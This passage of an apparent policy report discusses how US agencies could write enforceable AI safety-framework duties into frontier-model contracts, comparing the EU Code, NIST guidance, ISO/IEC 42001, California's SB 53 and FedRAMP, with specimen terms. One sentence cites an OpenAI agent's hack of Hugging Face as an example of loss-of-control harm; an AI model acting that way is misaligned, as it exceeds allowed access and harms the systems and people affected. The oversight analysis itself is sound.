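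Companies' public frameworks don't yet seem to meet the Code's standards. In June 2026, almost a year after the Code was published, the Future of Life Institute found that their thresholds were still rarely quantitative. The versions that companies send to the AI Office may be more precise, but an agency would have to read them to find out.

The Code's commitments on release apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so a developer that built a model only for the US government might never write a model report for it or bring in outside evaluators under the Code. That could be the model an agency most needs to know about, for example because it refuses fewer requests so that government staff can do defence work. A contract that borrows from the Code should apply these duties to every frontier model the agency receives, whether or not the company sells it in Europe.

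## NIST guidance and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks

A contracting officer who would hesitate to cite a European code would probably be comfortable citing documents from NIST, the federal standards agency, or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The obvious candidates are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), its draft guidance on misuse (AI 800-1), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI.

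Neither the NIST guidance nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a capability threshold. Only ISO/IEC 42001 has an established way for an outsider to find that a company has failed to meet it, and that finding would concern the company's management process, not how dangerous its model is.

| | AI RMF | AI 800-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it address catastrophic risk? | Only in passing | Yes, if someone misuses a model deliberately | Not specifically |
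| Does it set a threshold? | No | No, the company applies its own risk tolerance | No, the company sets its own risk criteria |
| Can an outsider find that a company failed it? | There is no official process | There is no official process | Yes |
| Who issues the finding? | Nobody | Nobody | A private certification body that the company hires |

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released the AI RMF in January 2023 for voluntary use, as NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* explains. It divides the work into four functions:

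- **Govern:** set policies and decide who is responsible for what.
- **Map:** work out where the organisation will use a system and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test for those risks and track them.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is meant for anyone who designs, develops, uses or evaluates AI, so a bank that screens loan applications could follow it as easily as a frontier developer. It says that if a system presents catastrophic risks, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them. But it doesn't define those risks, and it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. A developer could follow the whole framework and end up with strict thresholds, loose ones or none. The Generative AI Profile, a companion document from July 2024, lists help with chemical and biological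 weapons among the risks of generative AI, but it is also voluntary and sets no thresholds.

A clause requiring a company to "align with the AI RMF" would therefore give a contracting officer almost no grounds for rejection. It might not change much at the company either, since Microsoft, for example, already describes govern, map, measure and manage as the four pillars of its responsible AI programme.

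NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) now carries a notice that a revision is in progress. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Those edits alone would hardly affect catastrophic risk, but the revision may go further, so a contract that cites the AI RMF should name version 1.0. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure. That profile will guide operators of services such as power grids in their use of AI, not developers of frontier models.

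### AI 800-1 and its seven objectives

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or AI 800-1, is much closer to a safety framework. The US AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI, wrote it for the original developers of large general-purpose models. It covers the risk that people will deliberately use those models to harm public safety or national security, and has separate appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. The developer should aim to meet seven objectives:

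1. **Identify misuse risks.** Before building a model, the developer forecasts its abilities from similar models already in use. It then writes "threat profiles", which describe who might misuse the model, what tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and what harm would result.
2. **Plan.** It matches each expected ability to safeguards, explains why they should be enough, and decides what to do if tests show that they aren't.
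3. **Protect the model from unauthorised access.** If the model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, the developer should build it only once it has dealt sufficiently with the risk of theft, including by insiders.
4. **Measure the risk.** It tests the model's abilities during and after training, and has a red team try to get past the safeguards.
5. **Mitigate the risk before deployment.** It puts safeguards in place that are proportionate to the risk, and gathers evidence that they work before relying on them.
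6. **Monitor and respond to misuse.**
7. **Disclose how it manages misuse risk.**

The most useful parts of the NIST guidance for a contract are the lists of documentation attached to its practices. For each red-team exercise, the developer can record the risk it was meant to address, the goal, the team's members and expertise, and the resources, access and time they had. Suppose a company's threat profile describes a criminal group of ten people with six months to work, but its red team had four people and two weeks. A contracting officer could spot that mismatch without knowing any biology. The company would then have to explain how it compensated, perhaps by giving the red team more access to the model than the criminals would have, an option NIST recommends considering.

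Another idea worth borrowing is that companies can use a different approach if they document it in similar detail and explain why it works at least as well. In a contract, this would leave room for better methods while keeping companies from skipping steps without saying so.

However, AI 800-1 is weak as a pass-or-fail test. Developers may meet the objectives in whatever way they "deem appropriate and proportionate", and many recommendations begin with the word "consider". Similar wording made the companies' own frameworks hard to enforce. Under AI 800-1, the developer weighs its safeguards against its own risk tolerance, and no test result would oblige it to delay a release. A drafter would have to decide which recommendations to turn into duties.

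The draft's main gap is loss of control. NIST limits the draft to deliberate misuse and excludes accidental harm. The OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face would fall outside it unless a person had intended the hack. The draft also covers sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images, which are serious harms but don't belong in a clause on catastrophic risk.

NIST does not appear to have finalized AI 800-1. It published the first draft in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, after receiving feedback from more than 70 experts. Later that month, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for such guidelines. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) reports that the comment period ran until March 15, 2025. A March 2026 update to the article still treats the guide as a draft and describes it as an active project as of August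 2025. A company could reasonably object to a contract that made an unfinished draft binding, so copying the useful passages into the contract would be better than citing the document.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Private certification bodies, not ISO, carry out the audits and issue the certificates.

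ISO/IEC 42001 covers a management system, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". The standard provides a checklist of controls, and the organisation decides which ones apply and must justify leaving any out. The organisation also sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable.

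One of Microsoft's certificates, for example, covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, the AI assistants that work alongside Word, Excel and Teams, according to Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*. An independent auditor validated how Microsoft manages the risks of developing, deploying and operating those services. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that the services passed again in 2026 and that Microsoft brought a third product, Copilot Studio, under the same system. The certification's coverage includes governance, risk assessment, data management, transparency, human oversight and supplier management.

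At the time of that audit, Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 by default, with Anthropic's Claude models as an option. Microsoft conducts security and privacy reviews of outside model providers before using their models. Neither account suggests that the auditor checked whether OpenAI had tested whether GPT-5 could help with biological weapons, or how well OpenAI protects its model weights. Microsoft has a separate certificate that includes Azure AI Foundry Models, its service for offering models from OpenAI and others. That service is closer to the models themselves, but offering a model to customers is different from training one.

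Other companies' certificates also centre on products. Google's covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. Amazon's first covered four cloud services (Patil, *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*). The certification body Schellman explains that companies generally choose a scope around customer-facing services because customers are usually the ones who ask for the certificate. Companies can choose a wider scope, and an agency worried about a model that a developer has not released, or uses only in-house, would need them to do so.

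Even a wide scope wouldn't require a company to set a capability threshold. Suppose a company's procedures say that a committee must assess biological risk before each release. An auditor can check that the committee exists, that it met, and that someone recorded its decision. If the company skipped the meeting, the auditor can record a non-conformity, a formal finding that the company did not meet a requirement. But if the committee met, learned that the model tripled novices' success at weapons tasks, and approved the release anyway, the auditor might have nothing to record, because the company had never set a capability level at which it would refuse to release a model.

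Schellman certified Anthropic's AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025. Anthropic's capability thresholds came from a separate source, its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company's announcement listed among the existing work that the certification built on (Anthropic, 2025). Removing the pause commitment from that policy a year later probably didn't endanger the certificate, provided that Anthropic followed its own process for changing policies.

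The results of these audits reveal little. Amazon's follow-up audit in November 2025 produced no findings, and two consecutive audits of Microsoft's Copilot found no non-conformities. Both companies may run excellent systems, or the standard may be easy for a large company with experienced compliance staff to pass. EY CertifyPoint (2021) warned on a certificate it issued to Google under an older ISO standard for quality management that, because auditors only look at samples, the certificate was not meant to give any assurance about the organisation's performance. Audits under ISO/IEC 42001 also rely on samples, so the same caution applies.

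It isn't always clear who holds a certificate. CEPA names OpenAI among the certified companies. However, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated July 28, covers two other ISO standards but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may have gained the certificate later or left it out of that table. An agency should ask for the certificate itself and read its scope.

### ISO/IEC 42006 and the auditors

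ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. According to ISO (2025), it builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that audit management systems. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, links the need for specific rules on auditors' competence to the newness of this certification market.

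Several well-known ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are older than the rules in ISO/IEC 42006. Amazon got its first in November 2024, Anthropic in January 2025 and Microsoft's Copilot in March 2025. Later audits may have followed ISO/IEC 42006, and an agency can ask whether they did.

Accreditation bodies supervise the auditors. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, for example, accredits Schellman, which certified both Anthropic and Amazon. In January 2026 the UK Accreditation Service accredited BSI to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the first certification body accredited under its scheme. Accreditation should exclude auditors who don't understand AI management. It adds no requirements for the certified company, and an auditor who knows how to examine a risk process may still be unable to judge whether a test of a model's biological weapons capabilities was any good.

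### Circular A-119 and standards the public must buy

Companies can cite federal policy to argue for using ISO/IEC 42001. OMB Circular A-119, which implements the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, directs agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in purchasing and regulation instead of standards written only for the government, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. Voluntary consensus standards come from bodies whose process is open and balanced, with due process and a way to appeal. ISO/IEC 42001 very probably qualifies. The AI RMF fits this definition less well because NIST, a government agency, published it, although after wide consultation.

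A company would therefore have only a fairly weak argument that an agency must accept ISO/IEC 42001 in place of its own list of minimum elements. Under the Circular, a standard can be impractical if it would fail to serve the agency's needs, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no capability thresholds, so it can't serve the main purpose of a framework condition. The agency would be wise to record that reasoning in the contract file before anyone challenges it.

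Citing ISO/IEC 42001 also means citing a text the public has to buy. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* says Amazon can't give customers copies because ISO holds the copyright and sells its standards to help fund their development. Only a preview is free. ISO/IEC 42006 costs another 159 Swiss francs.

These prices are trivial for a frontier developer or a federal agency, but journalists, researchers and members of the public would also have to pay to find out what the government has required. The Circular's 2016 revision tells agencies to consider whether a standard is reasonably available when they incorporate it into a regulation, so the problem would be greater for a standard contract clause than for a single solicitation. An agency can avoid most of this by writing the duties in its own words and treating a certificate only as evidence that the developer meets some of them. NIST's publications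 are free to read, and a drafter can generally copy their text into a contract.

### Newer documents on frontier evaluation

NIST and CAISI have published several more technical documents since the second draft of AI 800-1. These documents mostly explain how to test or monitor a model, not what a developer should do with the results.

- **AI 800-2** is draft guidance on automated benchmark tests for language models, which CAISI opened for comment early in 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.
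- **AI 800-3** covers the statistics of such tests. Executive Gov describes it as a response to evaluations that mix up different measures of performance or fail to quantify uncertainty.
- **AI 800-4** collects current practices and open problems in monitoring AI systems after release, based on workshops and a review of the literature.

AI 800-3 is probably the most useful of these for a framework. Suppose a company's threshold is that novices succeed twice as often with the model as without it, and it measures a ratio of 1.8. If the plausible range is 1.3 to 2.5, the company can't be confident that the model is below the threshold. A contract could require the company to report that range as well as the single figure.

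For weight security, NIST has a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile and is adapting SP 800-53, its standard catalogue of security controls, for AI systems. Federal security staff already know that catalogue well. Once these documents are final, a contract could name specific protections from them, though the drafter would still have to decide which ones a company needs at each capability threshold.

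According to NIST, CAISI has also signed an agreement with GSA to support AI evaluation during procurement for USAi, GSA's platform for giving agencies access to AI tools. The agreement could give agencies evidence about the models they buy, but it doesn't set requirements for developers' frameworks. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the page that now describes CAISI under a new name, commits the center to guidelines, voluntary standards and evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It doesn't set requirements for developers' frameworks either.

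European standards bodies published their first standard for the AI Act in July 2026. CEPA explains that it deals with quality controls at providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category from the general-purpose models that the EU Code covers. The standard therefore wouldn't fill the gap for general-purpose models.

### Which parts of a framework they can support

AI 800-1 is the best of these documents on what a framework should contain, even though it is unfinished. ISO/IEC 42001 is better for showing that a company has the people and processes to carry the framework out.

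| Part of the framework | Best support | What the contract would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | AI 800-1, objective 1 | Loss of control, and risks from internal use |
| Capability thresholds | None | The thresholds, or a duty to set measurable ones |
| Testing | AI 800-1, objective 4, with AI 800-3 for the statistics | Which tests the company must run, and when |
| Safeguards against misuse | AI 800-1, objectives 2 and 5 | A test result that counts as failure |
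| Weight security | AI 800-1, objective 3, with SP 800-53 | A security level for each capability threshold |
| Governance and record-keeping | ISO/IEC 42001 | A scope that includes model development |
| Monitoring and incidents | AI 800-1, objective 6, with AI 800-4 | Reporting deadlines |

The table omits the AI RMF because AI 800-1 covers the same topics in more detail for frontier models. The RMF could still provide a shared vocabulary, since many federal staff already know its four functions. The EU Code is a better starting point for drafting thresholds because it at least requires companies to make them measurable.

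## When compliance with another regime should satisfy the contract

A frontier developer that sells to the government may already have written one framework for California and a fuller one for the EU's AI Office. Asking for a third would waste effort, but accepting either of the others unread would let California or EU rules determine what the agency gets. The best compromise is usually for the agency to let the company reuse its documents and to list whatever else the contract requires. Compliance with another regime should automatically count toward the contract only where the duty is clear-cut or someone independent has checked that the company meets it.

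### Four designs

| Design | Sample term |
|---|---|
| Full deemed compliance | "A Contractor that complies with section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code satisfies this clause." |
| Deemed compliance plus additions | "A framework that meets section 22757.12, as in force on January 1, 2026, satisfies this clause if it also contains the items in Attachment A." |
| Rebuttable presumption | "The Contracting Officer shall presume that a Contractor adhering to the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code of July 10, 2025 meets paragraphs (b) to (f), unless written evidence shows otherwise." |
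| Reuse of documents | "The Contractor may submit a document written for another authority if it marks where each required item appears, but doing so does not establish compliance." |

Suppose a company's SB 53 framework says the company protects model weights "in line with industry practice". Under full deemed compliance, the agency must accept that statement, because SB 53 requires only a description. If Attachment A calls for a named security level, the company must add one. Under a presumption, the framework passes unless the agency finds evidence against it. If the contract only allows the company to reuse its framework, the agency compares the passage with its own requirement and can reject it.

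A presumption of compliance would be hard for an agency to rebut because most of the evidence is inside the company. Agencies rarely proved that contractors had acted in bad faith on their subcontracting plans, and they would probably do no better here. The presumption should therefore lapse after events that anyone can see, such as a missed report, a serious incident, or a question that the company hasn't answered within 15 days. The company would then have to prove compliance in the ordinary way.

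The EU Code uses milder versions of two of these designs. Under the European Commission's text, a company that assigns responsibility for risk in the way the Code lists is presumed to have met the measure on assigning responsibility. A company can also refer in a model report to information it has already sent the AI Office instead of repeating it.

### What a federal contract would have to add

In the table below, "required" means that the regime imposes the duty itself. "Described only" means that the company must address the subject but the regime sets no standard for the answer.

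| | SB 53 | EU Code | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public framework | Required | Required in summary only, and only if needed to assess or reduce risk | Absent |
| Substantive thresholds | Described only | Required to be measurable; the company picks the level | Absent |
| Internal use | Described only, plus required summaries to the state | Required, but with no model report if the model stays in-house | Absent, unless the company includes it in the certificate's scope |
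| Weight security | Described only | Required, unless a more capable model is free to download | Absent |
| Outside evaluation | Described only | Required, with two exceptions | Absent for models; auditors check the management process |
| Adherence reporting | Described only, at each release | Required yearly, but the company keeps the result unless asked | Required for the management process only |
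| Incident deadline | Required: 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Required: 2 to 15 days | Absent |

For a company covered only by SB 53, the contract would have to add measurable thresholds, a stated level of security for model weights, outside testing before release and a yearly adherence report. It should also require reports of incidents that hurt nobody. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could count towards the governance and record-keeping requirements, but the company would need to supply nearly everything else.

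A company that follows both SB 53 and the Code already has some duty on every row of the table. The agency mainly needs its own copies of the documents that the company sends to the AI Office or keeps to itself. The testing and reporting duties should also cover models that the company uses only in-house or builds only for the US government.

The contract's deadline for reporting incidents could be shorter than California's without adding much work. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, so a company covered by either law will need to be able to report that quickly anyway. The agency would still need its own definition of an incident.

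### California's recognition of federal rules

SB 53 has a well-designed rule that counts compliance with certain federal standards as compliance with its own, though only for incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if the document's reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The document doesn't have to require any report to California.

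A developer that wants to use the federal route must declare its intent to the state. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If the developer fails to meet that standard, it violates California law. The state must revoke a federal document's designation if the document no longer qualifies.

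A federal drafter could copy nearly all of this. The credit covers one duty instead of the whole law, the company has to choose it openly, and the state can still penalise a failure to comply. The weak point is that someone in California has to notice when the federal rule changes.

A federal AI clause might also qualify for designation. If GSA wrote an incident-reporting duty aimed at catastrophic risk into its regulation, California could designate it, and contractors could then report once under the federal rule. A term in a single solicitation probably wouldn't qualify, because it isn't a law, regulation or guidance document. Without a designation, meeting the federal contract wouldn't excuse a company from SB 53, whose duties apply in addition to those under other laws.

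The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, is a looser precedent. It gives a company a defence if the company finds a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework. The act mainly bans particular harmful uses, such as systems intended to encourage self-harm. Substantial compliance with a profile that sets no thresholds would be far too vague a test for catastrophic risk.

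### How the Pentagon tightened "equivalent"

The closest federal precedent is in cloud security. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews cloud services for government use, and "Moderate" was its middle level of protection. Defense contractors that store sensitive defense information with an outside cloud provider must ensure the provider meets requirements "equivalent" to FedRAMP Moderate.

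The word "equivalent" left room for argument about proof. The Defense Department tightened the standard in a memo that Crowell & Moring's *No Longer Cloudy* (2024) describes. A provider without FedRAMP authorisation now needs an annual assessment by a FedRAMP-recognised outside firm showing that it meets all the Moderate controls. It must also give its security plan and the assessor's report to the contractor and the department. There are 323 controls, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *FedRAMP Moderate Equivalency for Cloud Service Providers Explained*, and the assessor must finish with no findings, so a promise to fix a gap later isn't enough.

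The standard for FedRAMP equivalency can be stricter than FedRAMP itself. JD Supra's *DOD Issues Memo on FedRAMP Requirements for Defense Contractors* notes that an agency can authorise a service with known gaps after weighing the risk. The difference makes some sense, because no agency has weighed the gaps in a service that is merely "equivalent". But a drafter then has to decide whether a substitute must be perfect or only as good as the original usually is. For a safety framework, the contract could reasonably require every minimum element but accept minor faults in how the company documents them.

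The memo makes the contractor responsible for checking the cloud provider and for reporting incidents. The same rule would work badly if an agency bought a frontier model through a reseller, which may have no right to see the developer's confidential test results. Even in cloud computing, contractors had to ask for access to the evidence. *Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?* (carleysalmon, 2024), a Microsoft employee's blog post, told them whom to contact for two of Microsoft's government cloud services, and Microsoft had to approve each request. An AI contract could avoid this problem by letting the developer send its evidence directly to the agency.

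### If the borrowed law weakens or disappears

Congress could preempt SB 53 partway through a three-year contract that accepts compliance with it. The FRONTIER Act could do this, and so could a Senate draft that would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

California could also narrow the law. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer." If the legislature raised the compute or revenue threshold, the law might no longer cover a contractor.

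A contract that accepts compliance with another law should cite a dated version of that law, attach its text and add a fallback duty: "If the cited law no longer binds the Contractor, the Contractor shall continue to perform the duties in Attachment B and shall send the Contracting Officer any report it would have sent to the state." The EU Code has a similar fallback. It lets a company skip some duties for a model by comparing it with an earlier safe model. If the earlier model loses that status, the company has six months to find another comparison or do the work it skipped. Six months is too long for a contract because new frontier models appear so often. The contract could give the company 30 days to change where it sends its reports and require testing and security to continue without a break.

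If the contract cites a dated version of the text, that version will get old. The Pentagon's memo instead requires the latest FedRAMP baseline (Federal News Network, *DoD’s new memo puts stricter requirements on cloud providers*). That is less risky when the federal government controls both documents, but some risk remains. FedRAMP finalised new certification rules in June 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification*). Its new "Class C" is the closest match to the old Moderate level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*), but the two aren't necessarily equivalent. A contract that relies on a label should also list the protections the agency expects from it.

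Federal schemes can stall as well. In July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which would have required outside certification more widely from November 10. Singsit (2026), in *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*, attributes the suspension to concern about the burden on small contractors. Self-assessments under the first phase continued, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). An agency that had planned to rely on the outside certificates would have needed its own way to check contractors' cybersecurity.

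### If a company signs only part of a code

xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU Code and must prove that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties in other ways, as the European Commission notes. A federal clause that accepted any "signatory of the EU Code" would be ambiguous about xAI, even though xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk. The same clause might let in a company that had signed only the other two chapters.

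Even a company that signed the full Code may not have put a particular model through every step, because it may have used the Code's exemptions from outside evaluation or security.

The contract should therefore name the chapter and the measures it relies on. For each model the agency buys, the company should list the exemptions it used. Where an exemption removed a duty that the agency needs, the contract's own version of that duty should apply. A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, should be able to qualify by proving that it does the same work, so that the agency doesn't lose a bidder only because the company didn't sign.

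### If the other regulator never checks

California has no routine review of whether companies follow their frameworks, and the EU's AI Office has yet to decide a case under the Code, so a clean record with either regulator might only mean that nobody has checked whether the company complied.

Formal approval can also mislead. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP authorised a major Microsoft cloud product although its reviewers could not vouch for the product's security. In 2024, the reviewers had complained about a lack of proper, detailed security documentation. An agency that saw only the authorisation would not have known about the reviewers' concerns.

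The agency should presume that compliance with another regime satisfies the contract only for elements that a regulator or independent assessor has examined in the past 12 months, and it should receive the findings as well as the certificate. The contract also needs a term like California's rule on designated federal standards: "A failure to meet a borrowed duty is a failure to perform this contract, whether or not another authority has found a violation." The agency could then act on its own evidence without waiting for regulators in California or the EU.

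### Savings against control

Using one set of documents for both regimes saves writing time and gives the company's staff a single set of thresholds to follow. It also makes the company's lawyers less likely to describe the same safeguard differently to two governments, and it lets the agency compare what it receives with what the company has published.

But reusing documents already provides most of these savings. Full deemed compliance would spare the company little more than writing a cross-reference table and the additions, and the agency some reading. Neither is a large burden, since there are only a few frontier developers. Full deemed compliance would also take away the agency's right to reject a threshold it considers far too high. A start-up outside both regimes would save nothing under either design, since it has no documents to reuse.

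Two better arguments support giving more credit for compliance with another regime. First, if every agency wrote its own list of additions, companies could face dozens of slightly different lists, so GSA should ideally maintain one for all agencies. Second, an agency with nobody to read the framework gains little from control over its content, and might do better to accept a competent outside assessor's finding than to keep a right of rejection it will never use.

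The credit an agency gives for compliance with another regime can also vary by element. An agency gives up little by accepting publication under SB 53 as meeting the contract's publication requirement, because anyone can check that the document is online. For outside evaluation, the agency can presume that compliance with the other regime satisfies the contract, provided that the company hands over the evaluator's report. The contract needs its own requirements for thresholds and weight security, because SB 53 sets no standard for either.

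## Writing the framework duty as contract terms that can be checked

If a contract sets its own requirements for thresholds and weight security, a reviewer has to be able to tell whether the company has met them. The wording of GSA's AI clause is too vague for that. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, called the "unbiased AI principles" unworkable "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation similarly said nobody could be sure what was meant by the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", which the final clause keeps. A framework clause that required "appropriate safeguards" would have the same problem.

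### An invented purchase

This example is invented, including all its sums, dates and sample terms. A civilian agency buys a one-year licence to a frontier model for $40 million. Offers are due on January 15, 2027, the agency awards the contract on March 1, and its staff can use the model from May 1 until April 30, 2028.

The duty appears in three places. The solicitation states that the agency will reject an offer without an acceptable framework, and lists the minimum elements and the test for each. The contract clause sets out the penalties and the duties that continue after award. The deliverables list specifies what the company must hand over and when. The agency also attaches the framework itself, with its version number and date, because a web link would lead to whatever version the company published next.

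The Energy Department's AI clause lets the government withhold payment on affected deliverables, but this doesn't help if the safety documents have no price. In the invented contract, $36 million pays for access to the model. The other $4 million is split equally between the framework with its annex, the test report, the security report and the two adherence reports.

| Deliverable | Content | Due | Recipient | The agency accepts it if |
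|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public text, plus a table showing where each minimum element appears | With the offer | Contracting officer and technical reviewer | Every element is present and says who does what, when, and what record will prove it |
| Confidential annex | Full text of everything removed from the public version | With the offer | Technical reviewer | Each removal has matching text, and nothing in the annex weakens a public promise |
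| Test report | Results for the model the agency will receive | March 15, 2027 | Technical reviewer | It covers every promised test, gives a range for each result, and states whether the model crossed each threshold |
| Security report | An outside assessor's findings on weight protection | March 15, 2027 | Technical reviewer | It is less than 12 months old, covers every system that stores the weights, and confirms the promised level |
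| Adherence reports | How the company followed the framework | November 15, 2027 and April 15, 2028 | Contracting officer and technical reviewer | Each covers every commitment and attaches the promised records |
| Change notice | Marked-up text, reasons, and the effect on the delivered model | 30 days before a weaker term would apply | Contracting officer | It identifies every altered commitment |
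| Incident report | What happened, which models were involved, and what the company has done | Within 72 hours of discovery | Contracting officer and agency security office | It answers each question on the form or says when the answer will follow |

The agency has 15 business days to accept or reject a scheduled deliverable. A rejection must name the failed test, and the company then has 10 business days to correct the document. Staff get no access until the agency has accepted the first four items. This prevents a busy officer from overlooking a missing item, which often happened with subcontracting reports. The agency can't wait for a complete incident report, so it acts on whatever arrives and asks for the rest.

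### Specimen minimum elements

The contract specifies what kind of answer each element needs, and the company fills in the details. A framework that meets the contract's terms might contain the following answers, which use biological weapons where an element needs an example.

| Element | Specimen answer | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | "We assess biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks with or without human direction, and loss of control. We search for other catastrophic risks every six months." | The headings, and a dated record of each search |
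| Measurable thresholds | "We compare the success rate of novices who use the model with that of novices who have only the internet. The model crosses the threshold if the top of the 95% range for the ratio is 2 or more." | The calculation, using the test results |
| Timing of tests | "We run every threshold test before release, and during development after six months or a fourfold increase in training compute, whichever comes first." | Test dates against the training log |
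| Mitigations | "We will not release a model past the threshold until outside testers have spent 300 hours attacking its filters and got answers to no more than 2% of a fixed set of dangerous questions." | The testers' log and results |
| Weight security | "Before a model crosses the threshold, every system that stores its weights will meet level 3 on the RAND scale." | The assessor's report against the company's list of systems |
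| Internal use | "We apply the same tests before more than 50 employees use a model, or before it acts without a person approving each step." | The register of in-house models |
| Named decision-maker | "The Chief Safety Officer approves or refuses each release in writing. Only the board can overrule that decision, and its minutes must give reasons." | The signed decision and any minutes |
| Incident response | "We can withdraw a model from all users within four hours, and we rehearse this twice a year." | The times recorded at each rehearsal |
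| Control of changes | "We notify customers 30 days before weakening any commitment, and we show the old and new text." | The date of the notice and the published text |

These answers can all be checked, but some of the numbers could still be poor. For example, a company might set the ratio at 10 instead of 2. Deciding whether that was acceptable would take technical judgement, but the contract gives the agency a definite number to object to.

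Precise promises are also easier to game. A company that owes 300 hours of testing could hire weak testers, so the annex should specify the testers' qualifications and how much access they get. Testing methods will improve during the year, so the contract should allow substitute tests on the terms AI 800-1 suggests, provided the reviewer agrees the new test is at least as demanding.

### Three vague phrases rewritten

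In August 2025, xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". An outsider could hardly disprove this, because xAI decides what is appropriate. A better version would be: "Every system that stores the delivered model's weights has met RAND level 3 since January 1, 2027, as our outside assessor confirmed on March 10." This statement is false if the company's list of those systems includes a server that the assessor never examined.

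Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework revision replaced the names of three councils with "appropriate governance function", so readers no longer know who decides. A contract could include this term: "The Chief Safety Officer decides whether to release a model that has crossed a threshold, and signs the decision before release." A reviewer would only have to compare the signature date with the release date. The term should use a job title rather than a person's name because people leave, but the company should tell the agency who holds the post.

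xAI also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to "may notify", which it can't break. It could have written: "We will notify the FBI within 24 hours of finding credible evidence that someone is using our model to prepare an attack that could kill people." The reviewer would compare the company's log with the time of the notice. This is the weakest of the three rewrites, because "credible" still takes judgement and a case that nobody logs will never come to light. Requiring the company to log every case its staff escalate, including those it decides not to report, would help.

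### How many models the duty covers

A developer's most dangerous model may be one it never sells. A duty that covers all the developer's frontier models would therefore do the most for safety, but that scope is also the most open to legal challenge.

The Procurement Act of 1949 lets the president set purchasing policy that promotes economy and efficiency. *Improving Economy and Efficiency in Federal Contracting* (2022) counts 35 executive orders that relied on this power between 1993 and March 2022, and finds that their scope expanded. The U.S. Code similarly limits GSA, which acts for other agencies when this benefits the government "in terms of economy, efficiency, or service".

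Courts traditionally gave presidents broad latitude, but the COVID-19 vaccine mandate for contractors tested its limits. President Biden's September 2021 order required a contract clause that, as the Fifth Circuit described it, would have made contractors ensure that nearly all their workers were vaccinated. OMB's acting director made the requirement binding by determining that it would improve economy and efficiency, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

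Despite that determination, the Eleventh Circuit agreed with seven states in *State of Georgia, et al v. President of the United States* (2022) that their challenge to the mandate would probably succeed, though it narrowed a nationwide injunction. Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Narrows Scope of Nationwide Preliminary Injunction of Contractor Vax Mandate* explains that the majority read the Act as letting the president direct officials in carrying out its specific provisions. The court wrote, in a passage JD Supra quotes, that an agency's "bare authority to set contract specifications and terms" did not show that Congress had granted a general power to require vaccination.

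The Fifth Circuit also upheld an injunction against the mandate. The Ninth Circuit sided with the government in 2023, but it vacated that ruling after President Biden ended the mandate, and the Supreme Court never settled the question.

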